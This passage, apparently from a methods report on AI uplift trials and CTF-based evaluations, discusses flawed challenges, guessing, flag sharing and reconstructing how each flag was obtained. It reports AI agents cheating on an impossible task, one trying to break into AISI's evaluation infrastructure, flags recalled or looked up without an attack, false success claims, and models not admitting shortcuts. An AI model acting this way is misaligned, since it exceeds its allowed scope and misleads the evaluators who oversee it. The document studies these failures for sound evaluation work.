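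The drops in success rates show how much the tested agents' old scores depended on the loopholes, but they can't be used to correct other agents' scores. Researchers also still cite old scores. *CyberEvolver* (2026), a study of agents that improve themselves as they work, includes a table of published CVE-Bench results. One is a 90% success rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, from February 2026, on 34 of the 40 tasks in version 1.0. That figure does not show how many of the successes would remain after the repairs. *CyberEvolver* itself used version 2.1.0, which had changed another criterion by requiring agents to run commands on the target instead of just uploading a file. Researchers who use a public challenge should therefore state which version they used.

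### Tasks that cannot be solved

In a trial, an impossible challenge can lead people to shortcuts, so some may score when everyone should get zero. On a working challenge, many people find the intended path before they think of looking for a shortcut. If that path doesn't exist, they spend all their remaining time on other routes, and a shortcut is the only way to score.

AISI describes a hacking task that an accidental misconfiguration had made impossible. The model kept trying to cheat and eventually tried to get into AISI's own evaluation infrastructure, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI thinks it could have succeeded against a less secure system.

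Misconfigured tests in 2026 also led models to act on real outside systems, as Anthropic and AISI's *Incident Report* describe. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the prompt made the agent believe that no solution existed within the task's scope. AISI sees good reason to believe that nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, but says this cannot be the whole explanation, because some agents behaved the same way when they had the instructions they needed. AISI is now adding checks that its tasks are correctly specified and solvable by the intended route.

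An unreachable file can produce a false success without any rule-breaking. Milner and colleagues describe a run in which DeepSeek V4 Pro had to download a program and find a flag in its help text. The download kept failing because the agent's machine could not find the server. The agent never ran the program, but it described the challenge as "well-known" and supplied the correct flag from memory. If an uplift trial used this challenge with the same fault, the control arm would score zero while people in the AI arm could ask the model for the flag, so the entire estimated uplift would come from the broken download.

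A challenge can also break after it has passed every test. OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a computer, relied on live websites. Zhu, Jin and colleagues found that changes to those sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the benchmark's web-browser section. Trials often run for weeks, so researchers should keep everything a challenge needs on their own systems and run the reference solution every day.

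The patched-target test needs some care for the same reason. Researchers who patch a shop with no other way in have deliberately made the task impossible. They can safely run the reference solution against the patched shop at the start, but they should give agents access to it only after the network check, with someone monitoring the runs.

### "Revenge" challenges

The repaired "revenge" versions that competition organisers release after an unintended solution can have unintended solutions of their own. The qualifying round of Code Blue CTF in 2018 included "something revenge", a program that compares its input with the flag. The program also runs several threads at once and does other suspicious things. *Code Blue CTF Quals 2018*, by a member of the CTF team hxp, explains how to solve the challenge while ignoring nearly all of that. The solution needed only the few lines that compare the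 input with the flag and print a message if they differ. The challenge's author confirmed that this solution was also unintended.

A repaired challenge is a new challenge, so it needs the whole check for shortcuts again. This repeat check is easy to skip in the middle of a trial, when participants are waiting.

### When a defect appears mid-trial

If researchers discover the web shop's backup file after some participants have finished, they can repair the shop for later participants, leave it unchanged for everyone, or drop it from both arms.

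Removing the backup partway through the trial creates two versions of the task. This does little harm if the same proportion of each arm gets each version, and the researchers can compare the arms within each version before combining the results. But if one arm is further along when the backup is removed, the comparison can be seriously biased. Suppose each arm has 60 people and AI access makes no difference. Half of all participants capture the flag while the backup is there, but only 35% do once it is gone. If 40 people in the AI arm and 20 in the control arm took part before the repair, the AI arm will finish with 20 + 7 = 27 flags and the control arm with 10 + 14 = 24. The researchers would find an uplift of five percentage points that came entirely from the schedule. They can prevent this by running both arms at the same pace, making any repair between sessions and recording which version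 each person had.

Leaving the backup in place keeps the task the same for everyone, and is often the best choice if traces clearly show who opened the file. Under the sample rule, those people may still attempt the injection, so the main result can remain usable, although some will lose interest once they have submitted a flag. If the defect lets participants reach systems outside the authorised scope, however, the researchers should pause the trial and close the hole, even if doing so damages the data.

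Dropping the task loses the most information, including the work of everyone who performed the injection properly, and if the trial had only one challenge, the researchers have to start again. Dropping it makes sense when they cannot tell from the traces which path a participant took, or when the task was impossible. They then have to drop it for all participants, including those who never found the shortcut.

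For tests of AI models, CAISI suggests that evaluators can discard the runs in which a model cheated if there are few of them, or mark them as failures if there are many. Discarding the people who used the backup is riskier in a randomised trial. If AI access helps people find the backup, the AI arm will lose more participants than the control arm, and the people who remain may differ in skill or persistence. Recording the shortcut as a failure to perform the injection at least keeps everyone in the comparison.

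The people who choose between these options should not know how the arms have scored so far, since each choice could move the result in a predictable direction. Better still, the protocol should set the defaults, which are to leave a shortcut that can be identified from traces, to pause for anything that reaches outside the scope, and to drop an impossible task. The final report should describe the defect even if the researchers think it made little difference. Zhu, Jin and colleagues ask benchmark developers to explain what they did about flaws they could not avoid and to estimate the effect on scores. For eight of the ten benchmarks they assessed, the developers did not acknowledge any weaknesses in design or implementation.

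## Ruling out guessed and shared flags

Repairing the target doesn't stop participants from guessing a flag or copying it from someone else. Hard-to-guess flags that differ for each participant help more, as does recording every wrong answer.

### The chance of a lucky guess

If the flag is equally likely to be any of *N* answers, a participant who knows nothing else and submits *k* different answers has a *k*/*N* chance of guessing it. If some answers are more likely than others, a sensible participant tries those first. Their chance of guessing the flag is then the sum of the probabilities of the answers they submit, which is higher than *k*/*N*.

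*N* depends on the kind of flag. The scoring server described in GZCTF's *Dynamic Flag* can put 12 random-looking digits in each flag, each with 16 possible values. That makes about 280 trillion possible flags, so guessing is impractical.

The number of possibilities is harder to estimate for a readable phrase. A joke about the challenge could be one of a dozen obvious ones or one that nobody else would think of. GZCTF can disguise a phrase by randomly swapping letters for similar-looking characters, so that "hello world" might become "He1lo_w0r1d". Someone who has guessed the phrase would then still have to guess the spelling. The number of possible spellings is the product of the number of forms each character can take, and GZCTF sets a minimum of 2³², or about 4.3 billion.

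Short factual answers are the easiest to guess. *Preventing Cheating in Hands-on Lab Assignments* (Vykopal, Švábenský and colleagues, 2022) describes university homework in which students had to find a remote-login service on a practice computer and submit its port, the number that identifies a service on a network. Such services usually run on a few well-known ports, so the researchers picked each student's port at random from 1500 to 65000, leaving out 2323, a familiar alternative for that service. They also picked a password from the numbers 1300 to 2000, leaving out the popular 1337. This gave 63,500 possible ports and 700 possible passwords. Students had five attempts at each task, so a blind guesser had a 1 in 12,700 chance of finding the port and a 1 in 140 chance of finding the password.

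Guessing can distort a trial's result if *N* is small and one arm submits more answers than the other. Suppose a question has 20 plausible answers, so that three tries give a 15% chance of success and ten tries give 50%. Each arm has 60 people, of whom 20 solve the challenge properly and 40 guess. The guessers in the control arm try three answers each, while those in the AI arm try ten because a chatbot can list candidates in seconds. On average, 6 people in the control arm and 20 in the AI arm will guess correctly. The totals are then 26 and 40, an apparent uplift of 23 percentage points that comes entirely from guessing.

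If both arms guess equally well, the measured effect shrinks instead. Suppose a proportion *g* of the people who can't solve the challenge guess the answer. A true solve rate of *p* then appears as *p* + (1 − *p*)*g*, and the difference between the arms is multiplied by 1 − *g*. With three tries each at the 20-answer question, *g* is 0.15, so a true uplift of 15 points would appear as 12.75 points.

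### Random flags and submission caps

A long random flag prevents nearly all guessing. Researchers can't always use one, though, because questions that give partial credit often have factual answers. A participant who has to name the file containing the bug in a 20-file program needs at most 20 tries. Researchers need to cap the number of submissions for such questions. They have to set the cap themselves on some scoring servers, such as GZCTF, whose *challenge management* settings allow unlimited attempts by default.

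Competition organisers tend to dislike caps on flag submissions. rCTF's *Things we will not implement* objects that honest teams mistype flags or paste the wrong string, and recommends limiting the rate of submissions instead. OpenChallSpec's *Advanced configuration options*, part of the documentation for a standard challenge format, warns that teams get around caps by testing flags on spare accounts. This happened at BYUCTF 2026, a competition run by students at Brigham Young University. camel4.dev's *We Had to Ban 65 Teams to Get a Top 10 Leaderboard* (2026), written by an organiser, reports that apart from AI use, by far the most common cheating they detected was opening a second team to evade submission limits. The limits applied to challenges that ask for facts from public sources, whose answers people can guess.

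Spare accounts are less of a problem in a trial, where researchers create and assign the accounts. OpenChallSpec exempts such closed events from its advice. A rate limit would do little to prevent guessing when a question has few plausible answers. If there are 20, a participant who can submit one every three minutes can try them all in an hour.

The cap still has to allow for honest mistakes, which are common. ACTION's *Scoreboard from the iCTF 2026* (2026) shows that teams in the undergraduate division submitted 284 correct flags and 2,318 wrong ones, about eight wrong for each correct one. A reasonable cap would be three tries for a short factual answer and a very large number for a random flag, with the same limits in both arms. The server can also reject a string without counting it as a try if it is in the wrong format or the participant has already tried it.

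Equal caps don't guarantee equal guessing. People in the control arm may give up after one try while people in the AI arm use all three, and an AI's guesses may be better. Still, if the 20 answers in the example above are equally likely, a cap of three would keep the false uplift to about 10 points on average, even if nobody in the control arm guessed.

A badly written answer check can make a cap useless. Some servers accept any submission that matches a pattern, and OpenChallSpec reminds organisers to mark where the pattern begins and ends. Without those marks, the server accepts any text that contains the right answer, so a participant could submit all 20 candidates in one try.

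Participants can also submit guesses to the target instead of the scoring server. If a six-digit code protected the web shop's administrator account, a program could try every code on the shop, however long the flag was. rCTF warns organisers about any shared target that someone can solve by trying 2²⁴ (about 17 million) possibilities or fewer. It suggests slowing down connections or making the secret longer.

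### Flags that an AI makes up

CAISI searched its records of 14 models attempting Cybench and found that every model had tried to guess the flag on at least one of the 40 challenges, typically by combining words or clues from the challenge's description. Some models guessed in most of their attempts. No guess succeeded, although Cybench flags can be readable phrases. The newest of these models was GPT-5, so later models may guess better. CAISI's result also doesn't apply to questions with only 20 plausible answers.

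A wrong flag from an AI can also be an honest mistake. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, tested 13 open-source systems that automate penetration tests with language models. They call it "flag hallucination" when a system submits a false flag and stops work, believing that it has succeeded. They list 28 such cases from six of the systems, counting each combination of system and challenge once. On one challenge, the website's homepage contained an encoded string that decoded to "{I'm_a_Script_Kiddie}", and three systems took this for the flag. In another run, a system sent the website some test text in the format of a flag, saw the site display it, and mistook it for the real flag.

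The software around the model caused some of the errors. One system automatically submitted anything in the model's output that looked like a flag, including the placeholder "flag{...}". Peng and colleagues think better design can prevent this kind of error, but they expect systems to keep misreading strings on the target. They saw such errors with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 as well as with the DeepSeek model used in most of their tests.

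None of these false flags would score in a trial, but they could still affect the result. A participant who trusts the chatbot may waste tries on them. If this happens often, a tight cap on tries will hurt the AI arm more than the control arm and make the uplift look smaller than it is. This is a good reason to allow many tries when the flag is random. Researchers can also avoid putting anything in the challenge that looks like a flag but isn't one. rCTF advises against deliberate decoys because they waste people's time. If participants' files need a dummy flag, it should be obviously fake.

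A made-up flag in the control arm of a trial may show that a participant is secretly using AI. The organisers of RITSEC CTF 2026 banned the use of language models to solve challenges. One of them reports in *ritsec 2026* (sylvie.fyi, 2026) that they disqualified a little over 100 of about 800 teams, most of them for submitting plausible flags that an AI had apparently invented. About 20 teams appealed, and the organisers reversed one decision. The low number of reversals doesn't establish how accurate the method is, because the organisers judged the appeals themselves, and a person who is stuck can also invent a plausible flag. Researchers who find a made-up flag should check what the participant was doing at the time before drawing any conclusion.

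### A different flag for each participant

The usual remedy for copying is to give each participant a different flag, since participants can pass on a long random flag as easily as a short one. In the web-shop trial, the researchers can store a different random flag in each participant's copy of the shop and record who has which. If one participant submits another's flag, the scoring server marks it as wrong and logs whose flag it was. New flags also make any flag from a published solution useless.

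The largest study of flag copying comes from picoCTF, a competition for American school students run by Carnegie Mellon University. *Automatic Problem Generation for Capture-the-Flag Competitions* (Burket, Chapman and colleagues, 2015) reports on the 2014 event, in which 3,185 eligible teams competed for 12 days. Ten of the 66 challenges came in 100 versions with different flags, and the organisers assigned the versions at random. The researchers counted a flag as shared when a team submitted one that was wrong for its own version but right for another.

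Shared flags made up 1,081 of 127,412 submissions, or about 0.8%, but 14% of teams submitted at least one. After removing repeated submissions, Burket and colleagues had 530 cases left. In 68% of them, the team later solved its own version of the challenge.

The 0.8% figure understates how common copying was, because only 16,604 of the 127,412 submissions were correct. If every team had had the same flag, all 530 cases could have counted as solves, or about 3% of all solves. In roughly 170 of those cases, the team never solved its own version, so about 1% of solves would have been entirely undeserved.

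The problem was also much worse on some challenges than on others. On a cryptography challenge called Repeated XOR, 182 teams solved their own version, and another 42 submitted a shared flag and never solved it. If every team had been given the same flag, those 42 would have made up 19% of the apparent solves. Most of them probably got the flag from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, where someone had posted it in reply to a student's request for help. A trial with only a few challenges could happen to include one whose flag had been shared this widely.

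Flags that were easy to say aloud were shared more. A challenge whose solution was the title of a Disney song had 165 cases of sharing, while one whose flag had 40 random characters had three. Some of the 165 cases may have been guesses, because a team that knew the answers were Disney songs could have submitted a title that happened to belong to another team. This weakness in the method matters much less for long random flags, where a match is almost certainly a copy.

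Having many versions of a challenge can introduce faults that affect only some of them. In one picoCTF challenge, students had to decrypt a message, and the software chose a random key for each version. One of the 100 keys was zero, which left the message unencrypted, so teams with that version could read the flag directly. In another challenge, a bug in the answer check rejected correct flags in about one in 13 versions. The organisers had solved several versions of every challenge by hand and missed this. In a trial, researchers should run the reference solution automatically on every participant's copy and submit the resulting flag to the scoring server.

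### Seven suspicious cases

A matching flag still needs interpretation, as the homework assignment with the random ports shows. Vykopal and colleagues gave it to 207 students in 2021. Five of the eight tasks had different answers for each student, and they told the students in advance that sharing answers was forbidden and would not work. The researchers found seven suspicious cases, only three of which involved someone else's answer.

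In one of the three, a student submitted a classmate's port number before starting his own practice computer. The students explained that he had borrowed the classmate's laptop because his own had technical problems. In another, a student submitted a port number that a classmate correctly submitted 90 seconds later. The first student said he had "typed a random number". With 63,500 possible ports and about 200 classmates, the chance that a random port would match anyone's is about 0.3%, so the researchers reasonably doubted this. The third match was the string "asd", three neighbouring letters on a keyboard, which the researchers dismissed as a coincidence.

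The other four cases came from the timing and location of submissions. Three students finished a task in 58 seconds, when someone who already knew every step would have needed 45. They may have had help or found a shortcut. The task was to intercept a secret as it crossed the network, but a different student admitted to just opening the file that contained it. One student was suspiciously fast on a task where everyone had the same answer. Two students submitted several answers within minutes of each other on the night before the deadline, which could have been chance.

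In the remaining case, two roommates submitted their answers to one task 68 seconds apart from the same internet address. One of them confessed that they had shared the steps but not the answer. Each had submitted the correct answer for his own copy of the task, so giving each copy a different answer could not have revealed the sharing.

### Shared methods

The roommates' case shows the main limit of unique flags. In the web shop, a participant could tell a friend exactly what to type into the login form. The friend would then carry out a real injection and capture their own flag, which would look like an independent solve. The trace might show no sign of the help except an unusual lack of failed attempts. This also makes the 68% figure from picoCTF harder to interpret. Burket and colleagues take it as an encouraging sign that students who copied flags still wanted to solve the challenge,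 but some of them may have gone back to the same friend and asked how to do it.

Researchers can make a method harder to pass on by varying the challenge itself, for example by putting the injection flaw in the login form for some participants and in the search box for others. But the versions may then differ in difficulty, which is why Burket and colleagues left challenges with larger variations out of the competition. In a trial, it would be safer to have everyone attempt the challenge within a short period, under supervision if possible, and to ask participants not to discuss it until the trial is over.

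Sharing between the arms matters most, because it makes AI access look less useful than it is. In the earlier example, each arm had 60 people, with 30 solvers in the AI arm and 21 in the control arm. If four more people in the control arm learn the method from friends in the AI arm and use it successfully, the control arm finishes with 25 solves and the uplift falls by almost half, from 15 percentage points to about 8. Unique flags would not detect this kind of sharing.

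Sharing within an arm tends to raise the measured uplift, because the arm with more solvers has more people who can help. If one solver in ten helps one friend in the same arm, the AI arm gains three solves and the control arm about two, and the uplift rises to between 16 and 17 points. The solves are also no longer independent, so the result is less certain than it would be with the same number of participants and no sharing.

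Researchers can reduce sharing between the arms by recruiting people who don't know each other. If they recruit from a class or a company, they can assign whole groups of friends to the same arm, but they will need more participants to get the same precision.

### Reading the wrong answers

Scoring servers usually ignore wrong answers after rejecting them, but their text is often informative. Researchers should save every submission with its time and the participant's identity. The table lists some common kinds of wrong answers.

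| Wrong answer | Likely explanation | Other possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Another participant's flag | Copying | A borrowed computer or a mix-up of accounts |
| Several plausible short answers in a row | Guessing | Confusion about what the question asks |
| A sensible phrase in flag format that appears nowhere in the challenge | An AI made it up | The participant made it up or found it on a website |
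| A dummy flag, or the participant's own test text | The participant or an AI mistook it for the flag | A test of how submission works |
| The flag from an earlier, public version of the challenge | A published solution or an AI's memory | The participant once played the original |
| The right flag with a character missing | A copying or typing error | None likely |

The flag from an earlier version is especially useful. If researchers reuse a public challenge with a new flag, anyone who submits the old one almost certainly got it from somewhere other than the target. They may still solve the challenge properly later, but the researchers will know to check closely how they did it.

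Without unique flags, researchers can get some of the same information by making participants solve challenges in a fixed order. In the course described in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Using Capture the Flag Games in University Courses*, a student in two cases submitted the flag for a challenge they had not yet unlocked. Seven solves also took between 9 and 53 seconds, although an expert who made no mistakes would have needed 75. When instructors questioned the students with suspicious submissions, three admitted to using flags from classmates. Others said they had discussed the approach in a group and then solved the challenge themselves.

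AI agents have made wrong answers more common and harder to interpret. In *Skill or Shortcut?*, Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026) describe the 2026 picoCTF, where some accounts submitted large numbers of wrong flags faster than a person could. Several participants who contested their disqualification said their agents had found websites claiming to list the competition's flags and had submitted strings from them without checking. The strings were fake. Kearns and colleagues call this finding preliminary and don't give the number of cases, but it suggests that when several participants submit the same false flag, researchers should search for it online before they suspect collusion.

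### Fast solves and leaked flags

In the same competition, the median time from the opening to the first solve of a hard challenge fell from about 40 minutes in 2024 and 2025 to 5 minutes in 2026. The share of teams that solved a typical hard challenge rose from between 5% and 7% in earlier years to more than 18%, and the top 50 teams all completed every challenge.

Kearns and colleagues think AI is the most likely cause of the faster solves in 2026, and they argue that leaked flags can't explain them. In their experience, a leak produces a delayed cluster of solves among weaker teams. The 2026 speedup began as soon as the competition opened, occurred on new challenges, and affected the strongest teams most.

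They are right about the first solves. Copying between competitors can't make a first solve faster, because the first team to solve a challenge has no other team to copy from. The two big public leaks of 2014, the Stack Overflow answer and one player's YouTube solutions, also came several days into the competition. The player began posting on YouTube five days in, and the number of teams submitting one of the flags leaked there for the wrong version rose sharply only after that.

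But the time of the first solve describes only one team per challenge, and some of the rest of the 18% could have copied their flags from a faster team at any point in the next ten days. Private sharing also looks different from a public leak. In 2014, about a third of the flags shared between teams at the same school came within minutes of the original solve. Burket and colleagues were surprised to find high-scoring teams among those that shared, though none of them won prize money. A leak before the competition, for instance from someone who had tested the challenges, could also have produced fast solves by strong teams from the opening minute.

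Kearns and colleagues also consider whether the challenges had become easier or the participants stronger, and reject both explanations. They don't discuss unintended solutions, although a flag the designer left exposed can also be found within five minutes.

Evidence from other competitions supports their view that AI made teams faster. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (2026) reports that at an annual competition run by the training company Hack The Box, the median solve time fell from 26 hours after the start in 2024 to 13.8 hours in 2026. The challenges and participants also changed, and the company can't separate their effects from AI's. A November 2025 competition allowed a better comparison because teams with and without AI attempted the same challenges. The best teams with AI worked three to four times faster. AI is therefore the most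 likely explanation for picoCTF's fast first solves. To find out how much copying followed those solves, picoCTF's organisers would need to count submissions that matched another team's flag, as they did in 2014.

Speed is a poor test for cheating in an uplift trial, because AI access is supposed to make people faster. If researchers investigate everyone who beats an expert's time, they will mostly investigate the AI arm. An extremely fast solve is more suspicious in the control arm, where it may mean the participant had help from a friend or a hidden chatbot. The RITSEC organisers designed several challenges to take a competent person 20 to 30 minutes but an AI almost no time. They asked fast teams to explain their solutions and disqualified nobody for speed alone.

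Submission times can also be misleading, because participants may hold on to a flag and submit it later. Two flags submitted a few seconds apart may represent hours of work. RITSEC required teams to submit each flag as soon as they found it, so they could no longer excuse suspiciously quick submissions by saying they had held the flags for a while. A trial can easily adopt the same rule, and its researchers can then compare the submission time with when the flag first appeared on the participant's screen.

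## Establishing how each flag was obtained

Researchers can compare a submission time with the flag's first appearance on screen only if they recorded the screen. They have to decide what to record before the trial, and that choice limits which shortcuts they can recognise later. The web shop's log, for example, will show who downloaded the database backup but not who got the flag in a text message from a friend.

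### Records of the attack

The target's logs are a good place to start, because nobody can attack the shop without contacting it. An ordinary web server log lists each request with its time, the page requested and whether the server supplied it. These details are usually enough to identify the backup download and the account-page attack. The log may not show the injection, because web servers usually record a page's address but not what a visitor typed into a form. The researchers therefore also need a log of the commands the shop sends to its database. They should send both logs to a separate machine, so that a participant who takes over the server can't alter them.

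The shop can also log every page it sends that contains the flag. If a participant submits the right flag and the shop never sent it to them, they probably got it elsewhere. However, a participant can sometimes get the flag from the shop without the log recording it. They might download a compressed backup file, in which the flag doesn't appear as plain text, or use time-based injection to work out the flag one character at a time from the database's pauses. Some challenges, such as decrypting a file, have no target to log because participants do all the work on their own machines.

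Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, recorded what participants did in unusual detail. Ten security professionals looked for vulnerabilities in a university network of about 8,000 machines. Each worked on a supplied computer that saved screen video, every command and its output, the name of the active window, and each network connection with the program that made it. Participants also typed short notes on what they were trying and why. Every record had a timestamp, so the researchers could line them up afterwards.

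Command logs are easy to search, but they leave out whatever a participant does in a browser. Video includes the browser, but somebody has to watch it, and 120 people working four hours each produce 480 hours of video. Neither shows what a participant does on a phone. Gaps in activity are poor evidence of hidden work, because some of Lin and colleagues' participants started a long scan, left it running and came back for the results.

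In the AI arm, researchers can also use the conversations with the AI. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), a study of a 24-hour competition, used the researchers' own server to record every prompt and reply. Researchers can search such a record for the first reply that contains the flag. If the AI can run commands itself, they also need those commands and their results. The AI's own account is a poor substitute, since AISI found that models did not reliably admit to shortcuts when asked.

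The table lists what each record would contain for the main routes in the web shop.

| Route | Shop's logs | Recording of the participant's machine | AI conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection | A database command with the injected text | The text going into the login form | Possibly the same text |
| Account page | A customer's request for the administrator's record | The administrator's record open in a customer's session | Possibly advice to change the customer number |
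| Backup file | A download from the public folder | The file open, with the flag in it | Possibly a suggestion to look for backups |
| Guess | No response containing the flag | The flag typed straight into the scoring page | Possibly a list of candidates |
| Friend's message | No response containing the flag | The message, unless it came by phone | Nothing |
| AI's memory | No response containing the flag | The flag copied from the chat window | The flag, before any attack |

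Researchers can learn more from submissions by adding checkpoints along the intended path. For example, the shop could display a second string on the page that greets the administrator after login. Someone who read the backup would never see that page. However, participants can copy these strings like any other flag, and a checkpoint question such as "Which form is vulnerable?" is a hint.

The designer can also put a different flag in each place where one is exposed. If the designer decides to leave the backup in the public folder, the backup can contain its own flag, which the scoring server accepts and records separately. The submitted flag then shows which route was used without any review, but this works only for routes the designer knows about.

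### Asking participants to explain

The easiest check is to ask people how they captured the flag. Chothia and Novakovic (2015), in *An Offline Capture The Flag-Style Virtual Machine*, compared flags with written explanations in cybersecurity courses at the University of Birmingham. Students captured flags on a practice machine and described the steps they had taken. Where appropriate, they also explained the flaw and how to fix it.

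Students' flags, weighted for difficulty, agreed closely with their written marks. The correlation was 0.92, 0.84 and 0.93 across three runs of the course, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Everyone who submitted a valid flag for a question also got a good written mark for it. In one run, Chothia and Novakovic calculated what the second-year students would have scored on flags alone. These scores differed from the actual coursework marks by an average of 1.5 points out of 100, and by 9 at most.

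Among students with written marks of 70 or more, the top grade, the correlations were only 0.37, 0.22 and 0.68. Chothia and Novakovic conclude that flags measure basic technical ability well but do not measure deeper understanding. In the reverse-engineering exercise, for example, weaker students found vulnerabilities by trial and error, while the best could explain how the whole program worked. Part of the drop in correlation is probably due to the narrow range of marks, which tends to lower correlations.

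These results are reassuring about flags in a course like Birmingham's, but they don't justify skipping path checks in a trial. The markers checked the written answers against the flags, so the two measures were not independent. Students also knew they would have to explain each flag, and some said this made copying a flag pointless. In 2015 they had no chatbot to write a convincing explanation for them.

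Requiring both a flag and a written explanation helped catch copying. Four students submitted the same flag with very similar explanations and admitted copying when interviewed. Two others had each captured a flag on their own machine but copied the written answers, which checking only the flags would have missed.

In an uplift trial, marking explanations for understanding would be unfair to the AI arm, because an attack that uses injection text from a chatbot counts even if the participant can't say why it worked. A better question is about what happened, such as "What page were you on when you first saw the flag?", asked aloud within a few minutes of the submission. A reviewer can then check the answer against the recording. If the two conflict, the recording is better evidence, but the conflict is a reason to look more closely.

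### Repeating the attack

A participant who got the flag by attacking the shop can usually do it again. The researchers can provide a fresh copy of the shop, with a new flag and no backup file, and ask the participant to repeat the attack with the same tools, including the AI for those who had it. They should do this right after the submission, before the participant can ask anyone for the method.

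Lin and colleagues required reproduction steps with every vulnerability report. Their AI agent, ARTEMIS, also had a component that tried to reproduce each finding before submitting it, but some false reports still got through. In one, the agent said it had logged in with a default password because the server had replied "200 OK", the standard code for success, but the server had sent it back to the login page. An attempt to reproduce an attack should therefore end with capturing a new flag, which is harder to misread than a status code.

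A successful repeat is evidence that the participant can now perform the attack, but it doesn't establish how they got the original flag, since they might have read the backup first and worked out the injection afterwards. A failed repeat is also ambiguous, because some real exploits work only once in several attempts.

Reviewers can rerun the saved commands themselves instead of taking up participants' time. They can also run the commands on the patched shop to check that the attack depended on the planned flaw.

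### Putting a trace in order

With good records, a reviewer can reconstruct the path from the order of events. Milner and colleagues automated this for AI agents in August 2026 with a method called CTF-ABACUS:

1. **Order the trace.** In their system, one agent plans and others carry out the work, so the method merges all the actions into a single sequence. Each step consists of an action and its result. The agents' written reasoning doesn't count as a step, but the method keeps it because a flag may appear there first.
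2. **Label each step.** An AI judge assigns a phase of a penetration test, such as gathering information or exploitation, and a specific technique, such as probing a running service.
3. **Find the first real attack on the target.** This is a judgement, because the judge has no reference solution. An attack through any weakness can qualify.
4. **Find where the flag first appears.** It may be in the task environment, in an outside source or only in the agent's reasoning. The method ignores dummy flags.
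5. **Assign an origin.** If the flag came from the target after a real attack, the run is a genuine solve. If it came from the target with no attack before it, the method calls it an "undemonstrated exploit", which usually means that the flag was exposed. A flag from an outside source counts as looked up. If the flag appeared only in the agent's reasoning, people decide whether the agent derived it, remembered it or guessed it.

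A hypothetical session in the web shop shows where a human trial would need to go further.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:04 | The participant opens the login page |
| 10:31 | An injection logs them in as an ordinary customer |
| 10:52 | They open the backup file, and the flag appears on screen |
| 10:53 | They submit the flag |
| 11:20 | A second injection logs them in as the administrator, and the flag appears again |

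The real attack at 10:31 had nothing to do with the flag at 10:52, which anyone could have read in the backup. The ordering rule alone would still count this as a genuine solve, because the attack came first. Reviewers should therefore ask whether the step that revealed the flag depended on the attack. They should also keep reading after the submission, because the injection at 11:20 counts towards the main result under the sample rule for the web-shop trial, and a method that stops at the flag's first appearance would miss it.

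### The origins of 1,056 flags

Milner and colleagues applied CTF-ABACUS to 1,435 attempts by six AI models on 240 challenges. Two judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, separately assessed every attempt, to limit favouritism towards models from the judge's own family. The agents recovered 1,056 flags. By the Anthropic judge's labels, an executed attack supported 72.9% of these flags, reasoning that people had checked supported 10.9%, and neither supported the other 16.2%.

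The challenge exposed 151 of these unsupported flags, while the agents had recalled or looked up only 17. Designers who worry mainly about published solutions may therefore be neglecting the larger problem, at least with AI agents. Exposed flags are also easier to fix, because the designer controls the target.

The share of unsupported flags was 8.6% on the CTFTiny set of challenges and 31.0% on Cybench. The models differed much less. When Milner and colleagues counted only flags backed by an executed attack, each model's score fell by between 17.4% and 22.6%. Researchers running a trial therefore can't apply a correction from another set of challenges, even if their participants use one of the same models.

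Researchers have to judge each flag separately, even within a single challenge. Agents captured at least one flag on 196 of the challenges, and on 40.3% of those, some flags came from an executed attack and others did not.

One of Milner and colleagues' two case studies shows how misleading a trace can be. In the Cybench challenge "Back to the Past", a website exposes its version history to the public. The intended solution is to download the history, go back to an earlier version and read the flag in a deleted file. Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach the website, because its machine could not find the address and the local network had no such service. The agent instead went to the organisers' public code repository, where a write-up described every step and gave the flag. The trace therefore contained an accurate description of the intended attack, followed by the correct flag, although the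 agent had carried out none of the steps against the target.

To test the method, security researchers re-judged 92 runs without seeing its verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of its genuine solves and 86.7% of its undemonstrated exploits. The second figure is imprecise. If the sample had the same mix as the full set, it contained about 15 undemonstrated exploits, so two disagreements would produce that figure. Still, some error is certain, and the estimate of uplift has to allow for it. An AI auditor scored the labels 98.3 out of 100 on average for how well they fitted the traces, but the human check is better evidence because the auditor may make the same mistakes as the judges.

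Milner and colleagues also tried a much simpler method, in which a program found the command that first produced the flag and searched it for keywords suggesting a shortcut. Its F1 score was 0.28 out of a possible 1. This score combines the share of the program's alarms that were correct with the share of unsupported flags it caught. The program raised an alarm for 29.0% of unsupported flags and 28.2% of flags backed by an attack, so its alarms barely distinguished the two.

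Keywords fail because the same command can appear in an intended or an unintended solution. For example, a participant who runs "strings", which prints the readable text in a program, may be starting a proper analysis or may just see a flag that the designer forgot to hide. Summaries of whole runs did little better. The best single measure scored 0.617 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

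### AI reviewers with human confirmation

CAISI had more records than its staff could read, so it built a tool in which three AI models review each record for cheating. The models receive the full record, a list of known types of cheating with examples of what does and doesn't count, and information about the intended solution. Each model gives a confidence score from 1 to 10, a reason, and the numbers of the relevant messages so that a person can find them quickly. CAISI reported cases where the average confidence was at least 5, and people confirmed every reported case in which cheating had succeeded.

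CAISI's AI reviewers at first reported too many problems, including every internet search. Staff then read the reported runs and narrowed the criteria. Disagreements between the reviewers often came from an unclear rule, which CAISI rewrote. Giving the reviewers the intended solution helped greatly on CTF challenges, where designers hide flags in so many places that the reviewers had been mistaking ordinary captures for shortcuts.

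Milner and colleagues' judges did not have the intended solutions, so they could accept any real attack but found it harder to tell whether an attack was the planned one. A trial about injection needs that distinction, so its reviewers should have the reference solution. They also need the written rule for what counts, or they may treat every departure from the reference as a failure.

Scoring runs by their similarity to an expert's solution would routinely penalize real attacks that took a different route. *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents* (Shao, Rani and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI judge to compare a summary of each run with an expert's write-up and score it on six qualities, including exploitation method and efficiency. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher on average than Gemini 2.5 Flash, although it solved 24 challenges and Flash solved 32. The score may be useful for studying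 how systematically an agent works, but it doesn't establish where the flag came from. A participant who attacked the web shop through its account page could lose points even though the attack was real.

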